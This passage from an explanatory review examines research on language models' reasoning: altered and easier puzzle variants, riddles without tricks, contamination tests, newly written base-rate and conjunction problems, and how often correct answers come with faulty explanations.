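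The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one. All the chameleons then end up maroon, and the answer is yes.

All ten models did worse on the easy versions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% on the puzzles to 17.5% on the unpuzzles, and GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%. OpenAI's early reasoning models fell less, with o1 going from 86.7% to 59.8% and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. The paper's text gives the gaps as 9.1 points for o3 and 54 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the scores in its table give 13.4 and 61.9.

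For 64 of the unpuzzles, Malek and colleagues also ran the control, retelling the edited problem as a different story. In one retelling, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models they tested this way.

| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle retold |
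|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model did better on the retold versions than on the unpuzzles, which is good evidence that resemblance to the famous puzzles caused some of the errors. GPT-4o recovered 19 of the 25 points it had lost. But o1 recovered only 9 of its 27 and still got 41% of the retold problems wrong, so resemblance can't explain all of its failures. o3 did no worse on these unpuzzles than on the originals.

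Malek and colleagues checked the written solutions for steps or assumptions from the original puzzle that didn't belong in the new solution. They found them in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and 38 of o1's. In 22 cases, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to that of the original puzzle.

Some solutions that contained material from the wrong puzzle still reached the correct answer. GPT-4o gave only 19 correct answers, and 13 of them, about two-thirds, came from such solutions. Some of the material was merely superfluous, but not all of it.

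On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but its reasoning left out that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off. It added the number of purple chameleons to twice the number of yellow ones. The remainder when this sum is divided by 3 never changes, the kind of fact that proves the original puzzle impossible. The remainder is 0 at the start and would also be 0 if all the chameleons were maroon, so o1 concluded that they could all turn maroon.

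That inference is invalid, because the matching remainders rule out only one obstacle. If an island has only three chameleons, all purple, the remainder is 0, the same as if all three were maroon. But they can never turn maroon, because there are no chameleons of another colour for them to meet. A marker who checked only the final answer would give o1 full credit.

(Phantom Recall, another study of altered puzzles, comes up in a later section on checking a model's steps.)

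### Riddles without the trick

The unpuzzles were designed to be easy for people, so it would help to know how people do on similar problems. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested both people and language models on 30 riddles and 30 edited versions without the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, which is simply the next day.

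Nine models answered every item ten times, averaging 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the edited versions. A hundred adults each answered three riddles and three edited versions of riddles. Unlike the models, they did better on the edited versions, scoring 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the riddles. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to edited versions, the models had treated the question as a trick question.

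One objection is that the edited questions are strange. People ask "How is this possible?" when something seems impossible, so asking it about a man who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday encourages people to look for a trick. Some of the answers are also debatable. In the answer key, Christmas ends on 25 December, though in many churches the season lasts into January. For "Has keys and can open locks. What am I?", the expected answer is a locksmith or anyone who has keys, but a keychain seems just as good.

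Fascendini and colleagues ran into this problem. They had planned to accept only the expected answers, but found while marking that other answers also worked. For example, the cowboy could have arrived just after midnight on Sunday and left later that morning. The scores above come from a permissive marking scheme that accepts these answers. Under the strict scheme, people scored 36.7% on the riddles and 77.4% on the edited versions. Changing the scheme after seeing the answers isn't ideal, but under both schemes the models did worse on the edited versions than on the riddles, and people did better.

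Odd wording can't explain the whole difference, because people read the same questions and mostly answered them sensibly. But the comparison is not quite fair to the models. Fascendini and colleagues excluded eight human responses because the person already knew the riddle, whereas the models had evidently seen many of the riddles before. Someone who has heard the cowboy riddle ten times might also say "the horse is named Sunday" before noticing the word "Monday". A fairer comparison would use people who know the original riddles well.

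People fail on altered versions of other problems, including Wason's cards and the Monty Hall problem. So failing an altered version does not show that a model cannot reason, unless it shows the same about people. It does show that a correct answer to the original, from a model or a person, was weaker evidence of sound reasoning than it seemed.

To check whether the models had memorised the riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of the words of each original riddle and asked for the rest word for word. They chose 40% because 20% was often too little to identify the riddle, while after 60% little remained except a stock question such as "How is that possible?". The best performers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. All nine models could finish the one that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without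 ears", whose answer is an echo.

Models that recalled more of the riddles also solved more of them. A stronger model might be better at both remembering and solving, but it should then do better on the edited versions too. Instead, recall had opposite effects on the two versions. When a model's continuation was closer to the true text by one standard deviation (a measure of spread), its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the edited version were 0.76 times as high. Starting from an even chance, that would mean 59% on the riddle and 43% on the edited version.

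However, a model can remember a riddle and still solve an edited version of it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same number of riddles and solved nearly all of them (97.7% and 96.0%). On the edited versions, where the old answers no longer fit, Claude Opus 4.6 got 34.6% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 86.0%.

### With extended reasoning switched on

None of the nine models in the riddle experiment ran with extended reasoning switched on, and the instructions asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. A person who had to answer that quickly might also give the familiar solution, so the results may be weak evidence of how the same models answer when they can reason at length.

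The unpuzzles suggest that reasoning helps, since reasoning models such as o3 generally lost less accuracy than the others. But o3 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides its reasoning. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* by running the same models with extended reasoning off and on. Their 80 questions were simplified versions of ten classic puzzles, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers.

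| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 |

Extended reasoning made three of the four much worse. One question altered Fibonacci's puzzle about how many rabbits a breeding pair will produce, by making the pair permanently infertile. A model correctly answered that the number of rabbits never changes when it did not use extended reasoning. When it did, it rejected this reading as too trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary, and gave the usual Fibonacci sequence. Another question included an explicit statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

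Suspecting a mistake can be reasonable, because people do misremember famous puzzles and a helpful assistant might guess what they meant. Some of the edits also left more than one plausible answer, so Jang and colleagues added instructions such as "find the simplest valid solution".

They also gave Qwen3-32B altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With extended reasoning, it solved 30% of them. When they added a reminder that the problem contained no typing errors and should be followed as written, it solved between 36% and 43%, depending on the reminder's wording. So mistaking the alterations for typing errors seems to explain some of the failures, but far from all.

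Cutting the reasoning short helped more on the altered competition problems. When Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens and made it answer, its score on these problems rose from 30% to 51%, but its score on the originals fell from 73% to 29%. Long reasoning was essential for hard problems, but it also gave the model more opportunity to return to a familiar solution.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) tests reasoning in a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, though not on human-bias problems. Each problem lists, in shuffled order, who stands in front of whom in a line of 4 to 1,024 people, and the model must decide whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Each problem also has a matched version with the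 same answer, in which sentences like "Amy is in front of Bob" become "Bob is behind Amy".

Their main point is that a model should get both versions right, and that average scores can hide how often it doesn't. With minimal reasoning, the smaller model GPT-5-mini got both versions right in only 55% of pairs and exactly one right in 33%, even though it scored about the same on the original wording (70%) as on the matched wording (72%). If success on one version were unrelated to success on the other, it would still have got both right in about half of the pairs (0.70 × 0.72 = 0.50).

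GPT-5.4 did much better with reasoning. With reasoning off, it scored 77% on the original wording and 83% on the matched wording, and its two answers agreed in 79% of pairs. At high effort, it scored above 99% on both, and its answers agreed in 99% of pairs. In a separate set of problems with 2,048 people, it scored 94% at high effort on the original wording but only 65% on the matched wording. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented these problems, so the greater length may not be the only cause.

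The near-perfect scores could come from a shortcut much like halving. The question is always about the two ends of the line, so any sentence that puts Amy in front of someone shows that she is at the front. A model can therefore answer correctly without following the chain from one person to the next, and testing it on longer lines won't reveal this.

Reasoning may help less on the edited riddles, where GPT-5.4 scored only 43% without it, than on the randomly generated lines of people. Those lines have no famous answer for the model to fall back on, but the problem about infertile rabbits did, and the extra reasoning led the model back to it.

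## Prior exposure to the problems, and results on newly written ones

The companies behind the best-known models do not publish their training text, so outside researchers cannot search it for the Linda problem. They instead infer exposure by searching the web for the problem, asking the model to name or complete it, or comparing its scores on the original and a reworded version. All of these methods can miss real exposure, and most can also give false positives.

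### Detecting exposure from outside

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) applied versions of all these methods to MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They took nine questions per subject, 513 in all, and searched the web for the opening words of each. They counted a question as exposed if the top five results contained its correct answer and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences. By this standard, 13.8% were exposed.

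A search like this misses questions that appear only in the sixth result or later, in a book, or in different words, so Reddy and Karmakar treat 13.8% as the minimum share of the questions that are online. A particular model may have seen fewer, because a page may be missing from its training text or newer than the model. Results for single subjects mean very little because the samples can be small. Philosophy's 66.7%, for instance, is six questions out of nine.

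Reddy and Karmakar also estimate that exposure raises the average score by about four percentage points. They calculated this by multiplying the models' accuracy by the share of exposed questions and by 0.4, not by comparing scores on exposed and unexposed questions. Their formula gives a positive gain whenever any question is exposed.

A more direct way to check for prior exposure is to ask the model. A model that names the Monty Hall problem without prompting, or completes a long riddle word for word as some did in the riddle experiment, was almost certainly trained on it. A model that can't do this may still have been exposed, since it can learn that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 5 cents without learning to recite the question.

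Reddy and Karmakar hid parts of the exam questions and asked six models to restore them. In one test, they removed a wrong option and told the model which option was right. On average, the models reproduced the missing option exactly in 14.2% of cases and got at least half of its wording in 45.8%. In another test, they removed the longest word from the question, and the models supplied it in 47.4% of cases. On average, a model either got at least half of the option's wording or supplied the exact word on 72.5% of the questions.

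That figure is probably much too high as an estimate of memorisation. Reddy and Karmakar compare it with random guessing, which would almost never produce the right word, but a competent reader can infer some missing words from the rest of the question. Anyone who knows some geometry can fill the gap in "The angles of a ____ add up to 180 degrees". If the visible options are "both", "only the first" and "only the second", the missing one is obviously "neither". A fairer baseline would be how often models fill such gaps in questions they cannot have seen.

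DeepSeek-R1's results look like a technical fault, with the scoring software misreading its long replies. The model got at least half of the missing option in 76.6% of cases, more than any other model, but never reproduced an option or a word exactly. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that it had stored the ideas in the questions without their wording. That seems less likely, because it also answered only 29.2% of a set of ordinary, unaltered questions correctly, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

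For the comparison of wordings, GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each of 100 other questions, a paraphrase and a version that described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. The six models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. GPT-4o's own accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7% on the paraphrases. The size of the average drop on the indirect versions is uncertain. It is 7.0 points by these figures, but the same paper's results by subject put the average on the originals at 66.0%, which would make it 11.5 points.

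Exposure may explain only part of the drop, because the model also has to work out who or what an indirect description refers to, and an automatic paraphrase may be less clear than the original. The method can also miss exposure, since a model that has seen a question discussed in many wordings may recognise the paraphrase and show no drop.

### Remembering a questionnaire and understanding it

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models for prior exposure to four questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. The questionnaires cover personality and values, and include the widely used Big Five Inventory. In the hardest test, the model received only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, and had to write the item. Software then rated how close the model's text was in meaning to the real item, with 1 as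 the highest score.

The average was 0.31. A stock definition of the trait that the item measures scores 0.32, so the average model showed no sign of remembering particular items. GPT-5 scored 0.56, which is good evidence that it remembered many of them. When Han and colleagues showed the items with a key word missing, the models supplied the word 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time.

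The models did much better on questions about scoring. GPT-5 matched items to traits almost perfectly and stated how many points each response earns with an average error of 0.01 points. When it was asked to answer so as to get a particular score, it missed by 0.10 points on average, compared with about 1.7 for random answers on a five-point scale. None of this requires having seen the questionnaire, since anyone who reads "I see myself as someone who is reserved" can tell that it concerns extraversion and that agreeing should lower the score. Han and colleagues nevertheless count all these results as evidence of contamination.

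Neither study tested human-bias problems, and their percentages do not apply to such problems. Many exam questions appear on few web pages, if any, whereas the Linda problem is so widely published that a model has almost certainly seen it, and testing for exposure adds very little information. Such tests would be more useful for an obscure problem, although a negative result would be weak evidence that the model had not seen it.

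The difference between remembering an item and understanding how to score it also applies to bias problems, because a model may have been exposed to the answer, the method, or both.

### An unseen answer and a familiar method

Suppose 3% of the parts from a factory are cracked, and a scanner flags 80% of the cracked parts and 5% of the good ones. What is the probability that a flagged part is cracked? Of 2,000 parts, 60 are cracked, and the scanner flags 48 of them. It also flags 97 of the 1,940 good parts. So 48 of the 145 flagged parts are cracked, a probability of 33.1%.

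Many web pages explain Bayes' rule, but probably none gives 33.1% as the answer to a question about cracked parts. A model can easily recall the rule, but it cannot recall the answer, so it still has to apply the rule to the new numbers.

A new problem is therefore a good way to test whether a model can apply a rule, but it reveals little about whether the model checks that the rule fits. A model that puts any three percentages of this kind into Bayes' rule will solve every ordinary medical-test problem, however new the story. But it will give the wrong answer when asked what share of cracked parts the scanner flags, which is just 80%.

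A model cannot recall a solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In November 2026, Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it that month in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so the answer "true" alone would have added little, but the proof shows that AI can reach new results through valid reasoning. It does not show whether a model reasons or recalls when it is given a famous riddle whose answer it can remember.

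### New base-rate problems

Newly written bias problems bear more directly on the question. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave such problems to several recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The main aim was to test whether models judge better when they give five weighted estimates instead of one. Jhang published the plan on 22 October 2026, before collecting the main results, which leaves less room to choose flattering measures afterwards.

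The base-rate part used 20 new scenarios, each with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% and two levels of test accuracy. The prompts defined a positive result and stated that the person was chosen at random from the positive cases. For a test with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-positive rate, the correct answers are 8.33%, 50% and 79.41%. A model could have remembered the 8.33%, because the medical problem worked out earlier uses the same numbers, but remembering that answer would not be enough to answer correctly at the other two base rates.

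Jhang measured the response to the base rate with a *slope*, which relies on odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after a positive test = odds before the test × (hit rate / false-positive rate)

For this test the last term is 90/10 = 9. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so after a positive test the odds are 9 to 9, or 50%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, so the log odds of the correct answer rise by the same amount as the log odds of the base rate, and a graph of one against the other is a line with a slope of 1. Someone who answers 90% whatever the base rate has a slope of 0.

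Answers can have a slope of 1 and still be wrong. Someone who ignores the test and repeats the base rate, answering 1%, 10% and 30%, would have a slope of 1. Jhang therefore also calculated the average distance from the correct answer, which would be about 32 percentage points for this person.

GPT-6.1 Sol had a slope of 1.000 and an average error of 0.0017 points, and Sonnet 5.5 had a slope of 1.000 and an average error of 0.0024. Rounding the correct answers to two decimal places would alone produce an error of about 0.0018 points, so it explains essentially all of the error. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model with extended reasoning off, had an average error of only 0.022 points. The models also did equally well with percentages and with counts of people, although humans do much better with counts.

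Jhang planned formal tests for base-rate neglect but dropped them under a rule set in advance, because all the single-estimate answers in the trial runs were within one point of the correct answer. On the study's main question, asking for five weighted estimates made Sonnet 5.5 slightly less accurate, with an average error of about one point.

Answer matching seems unlikely to explain these results. The models evidently applied Bayes' rule to new numbers and got the arithmetic right. But the rule fitted every scenario, so we can't tell from these results whether a model would have noticed a scenario that the rule didn't fit.

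### Conjunctions judged separately and together

The conjunction problems in the same study were also new. Twenty of them described a person, then gave one detail that fit the description and one that was unlikely. In one of them, Tomasz spends his weekends hiking and keeps a notebook of every bird species he has seen. The model had to estimate the probability that he drives a long-haul truck, and the probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club.

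The model judged the statements either in separate conversations or all together. Jhang subtracted the probability of the unlikely detail from the probability of the conjunction. The result should never be above zero. The table shows the average differences in percentage points and each model's average error on the base-rate problems.

| Model | Base-rate error | Conjunction excess, judged separately | Conjunction excess, judged together |
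|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.002 | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.002 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.002 | +0.1 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.002 | −1.1 | −4.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.003 | +9.6 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.022 | +13.0 | −2.8 |

When gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B judged each statement in a separate conversation, they clearly made the human error, though both had solved the base-rate problems almost perfectly. On average, they rated the more specific description (such as a trucker who birdwatches) as considerably more probable than the general one (a trucker). The error disappeared from their averages when they judged the statements together. The other models showed no clear average error in either condition.

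Judging the statements separately tests something different from the original Linda problem. A model given only the statement about the birdwatching trucker has no other statement to compare it with, so it can't use the conjunction rule to choose a number. Its estimates will satisfy the rule only if they happen to be consistent across conversations. A model given all the statements together may apply the rule, or may only keep the numbers in its reply consistent with each other. Jhang's design can't distinguish between these explanations.

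An average below zero can also include individual errors. If a model puts one conjunction 5 points above its limit and another 15 points below, its average is −5, even though the first conjunction breaks the rule.

### GPT-5 and American voters

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) counted violations one by one in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, which Jhang cites. They used estimates that 553 Americans gave shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person gave 78 probabilities, such as the probability that Joe Biden would win Ohio, or that he would win both Ohio and Missouri.

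GPT-5 did the same task 553 times, each time playing a person with the age, gender, education and home state of one of the participants. Its instructions were to give first impressions and to answer as if the election result were still unknown. The software showed it only the seven most recent questions and answers, to imitate the limits of human memory.

People rated a conjunction above at least one of its parts in 58.5% of judgments, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5. People made the more extreme error of rating a conjunction above both of its parts in about 22% of judgments, compared with about 0.1% for GPT-5.

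Some of the human errors may be due to imprecision. When one event is nearly certain, the conjunction is about as probable as the other event, so a small slip with the response slider is enough to break the rule. People's estimates for Biden and for Donald Trump winning the same state should have added up to 100%, but the totals were off by 25 points on average, while GPT-5's were barely off. GPT-5's advantage may therefore come partly from giving more consistent numbers, not only from reasoning better about conjunctions.

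GPT-5's training text presumably included the election results, but this doesn't seem to explain why it broke the conjunction rule less often. It rated Trump more likely than Biden to win Georgia, which Biden won. When Imannezhad and colleagues asked about the 2028 election instead, without naming candidates, it broke the rule even less often, in 12.9% of judgments.

These questions have no famous answer that GPT-5 could have matched to do better than people. Still, GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in almost one judgment in five, though it can surely state the rule. The request for first impressions or the limited memory may have contributed, but Imannezhad and colleagues did not test how much either mattered. The personas' age, gender and education made little difference.

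### When the numbers are in a story

Jhang's main base-rate problems state the numbers clearly. In a follow-up with eight problems, the numbers were harder to pick out of the prose. Five models, most of them small or old, gave one estimate for each problem. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b still missed by less than 0.1 points on average. The other four ran without extended reasoning and missed by far more: Google's Gemma 4 by 11 points, GPT-4o mini by 16, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 by 24 and Qwen3-8B by 26.

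Some of the wrong answers resembled human ones. Across all the response formats in the follow-up, 14 of Qwen3-8B's 32 answers on the ordinary 0–100 scale repeated a percentage from the story, much as a person might answer with the test's hit rate.

The larger errors could have causes other than the prose. Jhang also changed how the models had to respond, and the averages include answers on unusual scales, such as 0 to 7. But the unusual scales can't explain all of the increase, because Qwen3-8B's single estimates were off by an average of 37 points even on the 0–100 scale, compared with 0.022 in the main experiment.

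Working through the arithmetic seems to help a great deal. In a later preregistered test, four models without extended reasoning missed by 5.05 points on average when they gave a single estimate, and by 0.76 when prompted to break the calculation into steps. A more rigid template required a starting probability, then an adjustment for the evidence, then a final estimate. On the prose problems, it cut Nemotron's error from 24 points to 17 but raised GPT-4o mini's from 16 to 25. Smaller models can evidently apply Bayes' rule to new numbers, but whether they do depends heavily on how the problem presents the numbers and what the models are prompted to write.

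## How often correct answers come with faulty explanations

Researchers can test a model's reasoning indirectly, by altering problems or writing new ones and looking at the pattern of its answers. They can also grade the explanations it gives with correct answers. Studies that did this found that the share of correct answers with faulty explanations ranged from under 10% to almost 90%, depending on the model, the problems and what counted as a fault.

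### Seven models from 2023

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven models twelve tasks, ten times each, and marked both the answers and the explanations. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the published one, and an explanation as illogical if it contained a factual error, a miscalculation or a breach of the rules of logic or probability. The table shows percentages of each model's 120 responses, except in the last column, which shows the share of correct responses that had illogical explanations.

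| Model | Correct, logical explanation | Correct, illogical explanation | Wrong answer, correct reasoning | Share of correct answers with an illogical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2 | 11.7 | 0.8 | 14 |
| Claude 2 | 55.0 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 15 |
| Bard | 35.8 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 13 |
| Llama 2 70B | 15.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 79 |
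| Llama 2 7B | 2.5 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 88 |

For GPT-4, the last column is 11.7 / (69.2 + 11.7), or 14%. This is the share of correct answers that came with faulty explanations, so it is the figure to use when judging whether a given correct answer was soundly reasoned. The raw rate in the second column can be misleading, because a model that gives few correct answers can't give many correct answers with faulty explanations. By the raw rate, Bard (23.3%) looks worse than the smallest Llama 2 (19.2%), but that Llama model gave only 26 correct answers, and 23 of them came with illogical explanations.

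Most of GPT-4's illogical explanations came from one problem. A high school has two programs with equally many classes. Boys make up 65% of program A and 45% of program B. A visitor walks into a random class, finds that 55% of the students are boys, and must guess the program. Program B is very slightly more likely, although A is tempting because boys are the majority there. The 55% is equally far from both programs' figures, but the share of boys varies more from class to class when the overall share is closer to half. For a class of 20 with 11 boys, the probability of program B is 50.6%.

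GPT-4 and Claude 2 answered this problem correctly in all ten runs but never gave a logical explanation. That is too consistent for guessing, so something reliably led them to B, but apparently not an argument they could write down. Without this problem, the share of correct answers with an illogical explanation falls to 5% for GPT-4 and 3% for Claude 2. A model's overall figure therefore depends heavily on which problems the researchers included.

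Bard's faulty explanations were spread across more problems. In one version of the medical-test problem, 0.01% of people have HIV, the test detects every infection, and 0.01% of healthy people test positive. Of 10,000 people, about one infected and one healthy person test positive, so the probability of infection after a positive test is about 50%, which someone with no idea might also guess. Bard got this right every time but explained it logically only twice.

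### What the categories leave unclear

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi label a response "human-like" if it makes the typical human error or if it is correct with a logical explanation. They report that 73.3% of GPT-4's responses were human-like, but this mostly reflects sound reasoning rather than human bias, since 83 of those 88 responses were correct with logical explanations. A model that answered every problem correctly and explained each answer logically would be rated 100% human-like, even though most people fail these problems.

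The scheme also counts any false statement as a fault, even if the argument doesn't need it. One task compares a hospital with about 100 births a month to one with about 10, and asks which is more likely to have a month with over 60% boys. The small hospital is, because percentages vary more in small samples. If a reply gives this reason but adds that the large hospital delivers 1,000 babies a year, when it delivers about 1,200, the stated rule counts the explanation as illogical, just as it would one claiming that small hospitals attract boys. Until someone separates these two kinds of fault in these responses (the next section covers how), the shares in the table may overstate how often the argument itself failed.

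### Correct reasoning with a wrong answer

Marking only the final answer, or *answer-only grading*, can also hide good reasoning. In a version of Wason's task that people find easier, letters to the USA need at least a 90-cent stamp. The four letters show a 90-cent stamp, the word "Italy", a 50-cent stamp and the word "USA", and the correct answer is to turn over the last two. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi quote a reply in which Bard went through the letters one by one and correctly concluded that it had to turn over both. But the reply began and ended with the answer that only the USA letter needed checking.

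Of Bard's 59 responses with correct reasoning, 16 (27%) had a wrong final answer, compared with one of GPT-4's 84. Later models still make this error. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave five models logic problems in which operators like "and" and "or" had unfamiliar names. On problems with seven levels of reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors, and in all 31 its steps were correct but its final answer was wrong.

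### Repeated runs, easier versions and recognition

The same model often gave different answers to the same question. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi left the models on their default settings, which make the choice of each word partly random. Even GPT-4, the most accurate of the seven models, gave both correct and incorrect answers on seven of the twelve tasks. It solved the Linda problem in six of ten runs, so a researcher who asked only once could have reported either success or failure.

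Versions of the problems that are easier for people mostly weren't easier for the models. GPT-4 solved the standard Wason task nine times and the stamp version six times, while Claude 2 solved the standard task six times and the stamp version four times. The exception was the HIV problem, where Claude 2 went from three correct answers to ten when the problem used counts of people instead of percentages. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the models had probably seen the standard versions in training. That is plausible, but the Monty Hall results can't support it, because GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Claude 2 solved the standard version every time and had no room to improve.

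Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's preprint appears to contain an error in the easier Monty Hall prompt. The prompt lists three possible arrangements of the car and goats, but as printed, two have goats behind all three doors and the third has the car behind the contestant's own door, so switching would never win. The same four models still recommended switching in all 40 runs, and 39 of their explanations counted as logical. If the models received the prompt as printed, they can't have got their answers from the list, and a careful reader would have pointed out the contradiction.

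Recognising the problem didn't ensure a good explanation. The middle-sized Llama 2 named the standard Monty Hall problem in nine of ten runs and advised switching in all ten, but only four of its explanations were logical. Claude 2 never named the problem, yet it answered correctly every time and gave nine logical explanations. GPT-4 usually named the standard version but never the easier one, and had perfect scores on both.

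### Linda and Mary

In *Analyzing Large language models chatbots*, Peruchini and Teixeira (2024) compared the Linda problem with one they wrote. In their problem, Mary is a smart 22-year-old student of natural sciences, a vegetarian who loves jogging and has three dogs. Is she more likely to be a waitress, or a waitress who is active in the environmental cause?

They gave both problems to the free versions of ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini in April 2024, 68 times each. In the short version the chatbot chose between two options, and in the long version it ranked eight. They told the chatbot in the prompt that this was a probability test. The table shows the percentage of responses in which the chatbot judged the single event more likely than the conjunction, gave reasoning that fitted the conjunction rule, and mentioned the rule or the fallacy.

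| Problem | Chatbot | Correct answer | Reasoning fits the rule | Mentions the rule or fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda, short | ChatGPT | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Linda, short | Gemini | 92.6 | 91.2 | 98.5 |
| Mary, short | ChatGPT | 42.6 | 19.1 | 0.0 |
| Mary, short | Gemini | 58.8 | 29.4 | 0.0 |
| Linda, long | ChatGPT | 55.9 | 54.4 | 26.5 |
| Linda, long | Gemini | 16.2 | 20.6 | 42.6 |
| Mary, long | ChatGPT | 26.5 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
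| Mary, long | Gemini | 41.2 | 27.9 | 0.0 |

On the short Linda problem, nearly every correct answer came with a correct reason. On the short Mary problem, ChatGPT answered correctly in 29 runs but reasoned correctly in only 13, so at least 16 of the 29 correct answers (55%) had a faulty explanation. The number could be higher, because some of the 13 may have ended in a wrong answer. At least half of Gemini's correct answers also had a faulty explanation.

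Many of the faulty explanations did not apply the conjunction rule. Some justified "waitress" on the grounds that it is a common job. One ChatGPT reply argued that being a waitress might be more common than being active in an environmental cause. This is the wrong comparison, since the question is whether Mary is more likely to be a waitress or to be both a waitress and active in an environmental cause. Other replies reasoned correctly without naming any rule, for instance by noting that "waitress" requires only one condition to be true.

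The chatbots often committed the conjunction fallacy even when they named it. They had evidently learned to associate the Linda problem with the phrase "conjunction fallacy" more reliably than they had learned to avoid the error. On the long version of the problem, Gemini mentioned the rule or the fallacy in 29 runs but ranked the options correctly in only 11. One ChatGPT reply defined the fallacy accurately and then ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. A Gemini reply chose the feminist bank teller and described the fallacy backwards, as a tendency to *underestimate* the probability of a specific event.

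Both models were weak even in 2024. Peruchini and Teixeira also show a reply in which GPT-4 solved the Mary problem and explained the conjunction rule correctly, but one reply is little evidence of how often GPT-4 would do so.

### Newer models on other problems

A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that grades current models' explanations on the classic human-bias problems. The riddle experiment comes closest. Fascendini and colleagues had a language model sort each one-sentence explanation by whether it relied on a trick or took the question literally. The model's labels agreed well with a person's on 240 responses. But the labels only identify the type of explanation, and a literal explanation can still be illogical.

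Better evidence comes from ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule for changing coloured grids from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. In *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, one model attempted 160 of these puzzles three times each, and another judged only its reasoning. In 38% of the 480 evaluations, the first model gave either a correct answer with flawed reasoning or a wrong answer with sound reasoning.

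That figure combines two different kinds of failure. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) separates them on the same kind of puzzle. The researchers asked each model to state its rule along with its answer, and people graded each rule as the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or one that didn't fit them. The table gives percentages for models that received the grids as numbers and could run code.

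| Solver | Grids correct | Correct grids with an unintended rule | Correct grids with a rule that fails the examples | Wrong grids with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 29.6 |
| People | 73.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | not collected |

The two kinds of mismatch together made up 23% of all puzzles for o3 and 24% for Claude Sonnet 4. About nine-tenths of o3's mismatches were correct grids without the intended rule, while more than half of Claude's were wrong grids with the intended rule. Grading only the answers would therefore overestimate how often o3 found the intended rule and underestimate how often Claude did.

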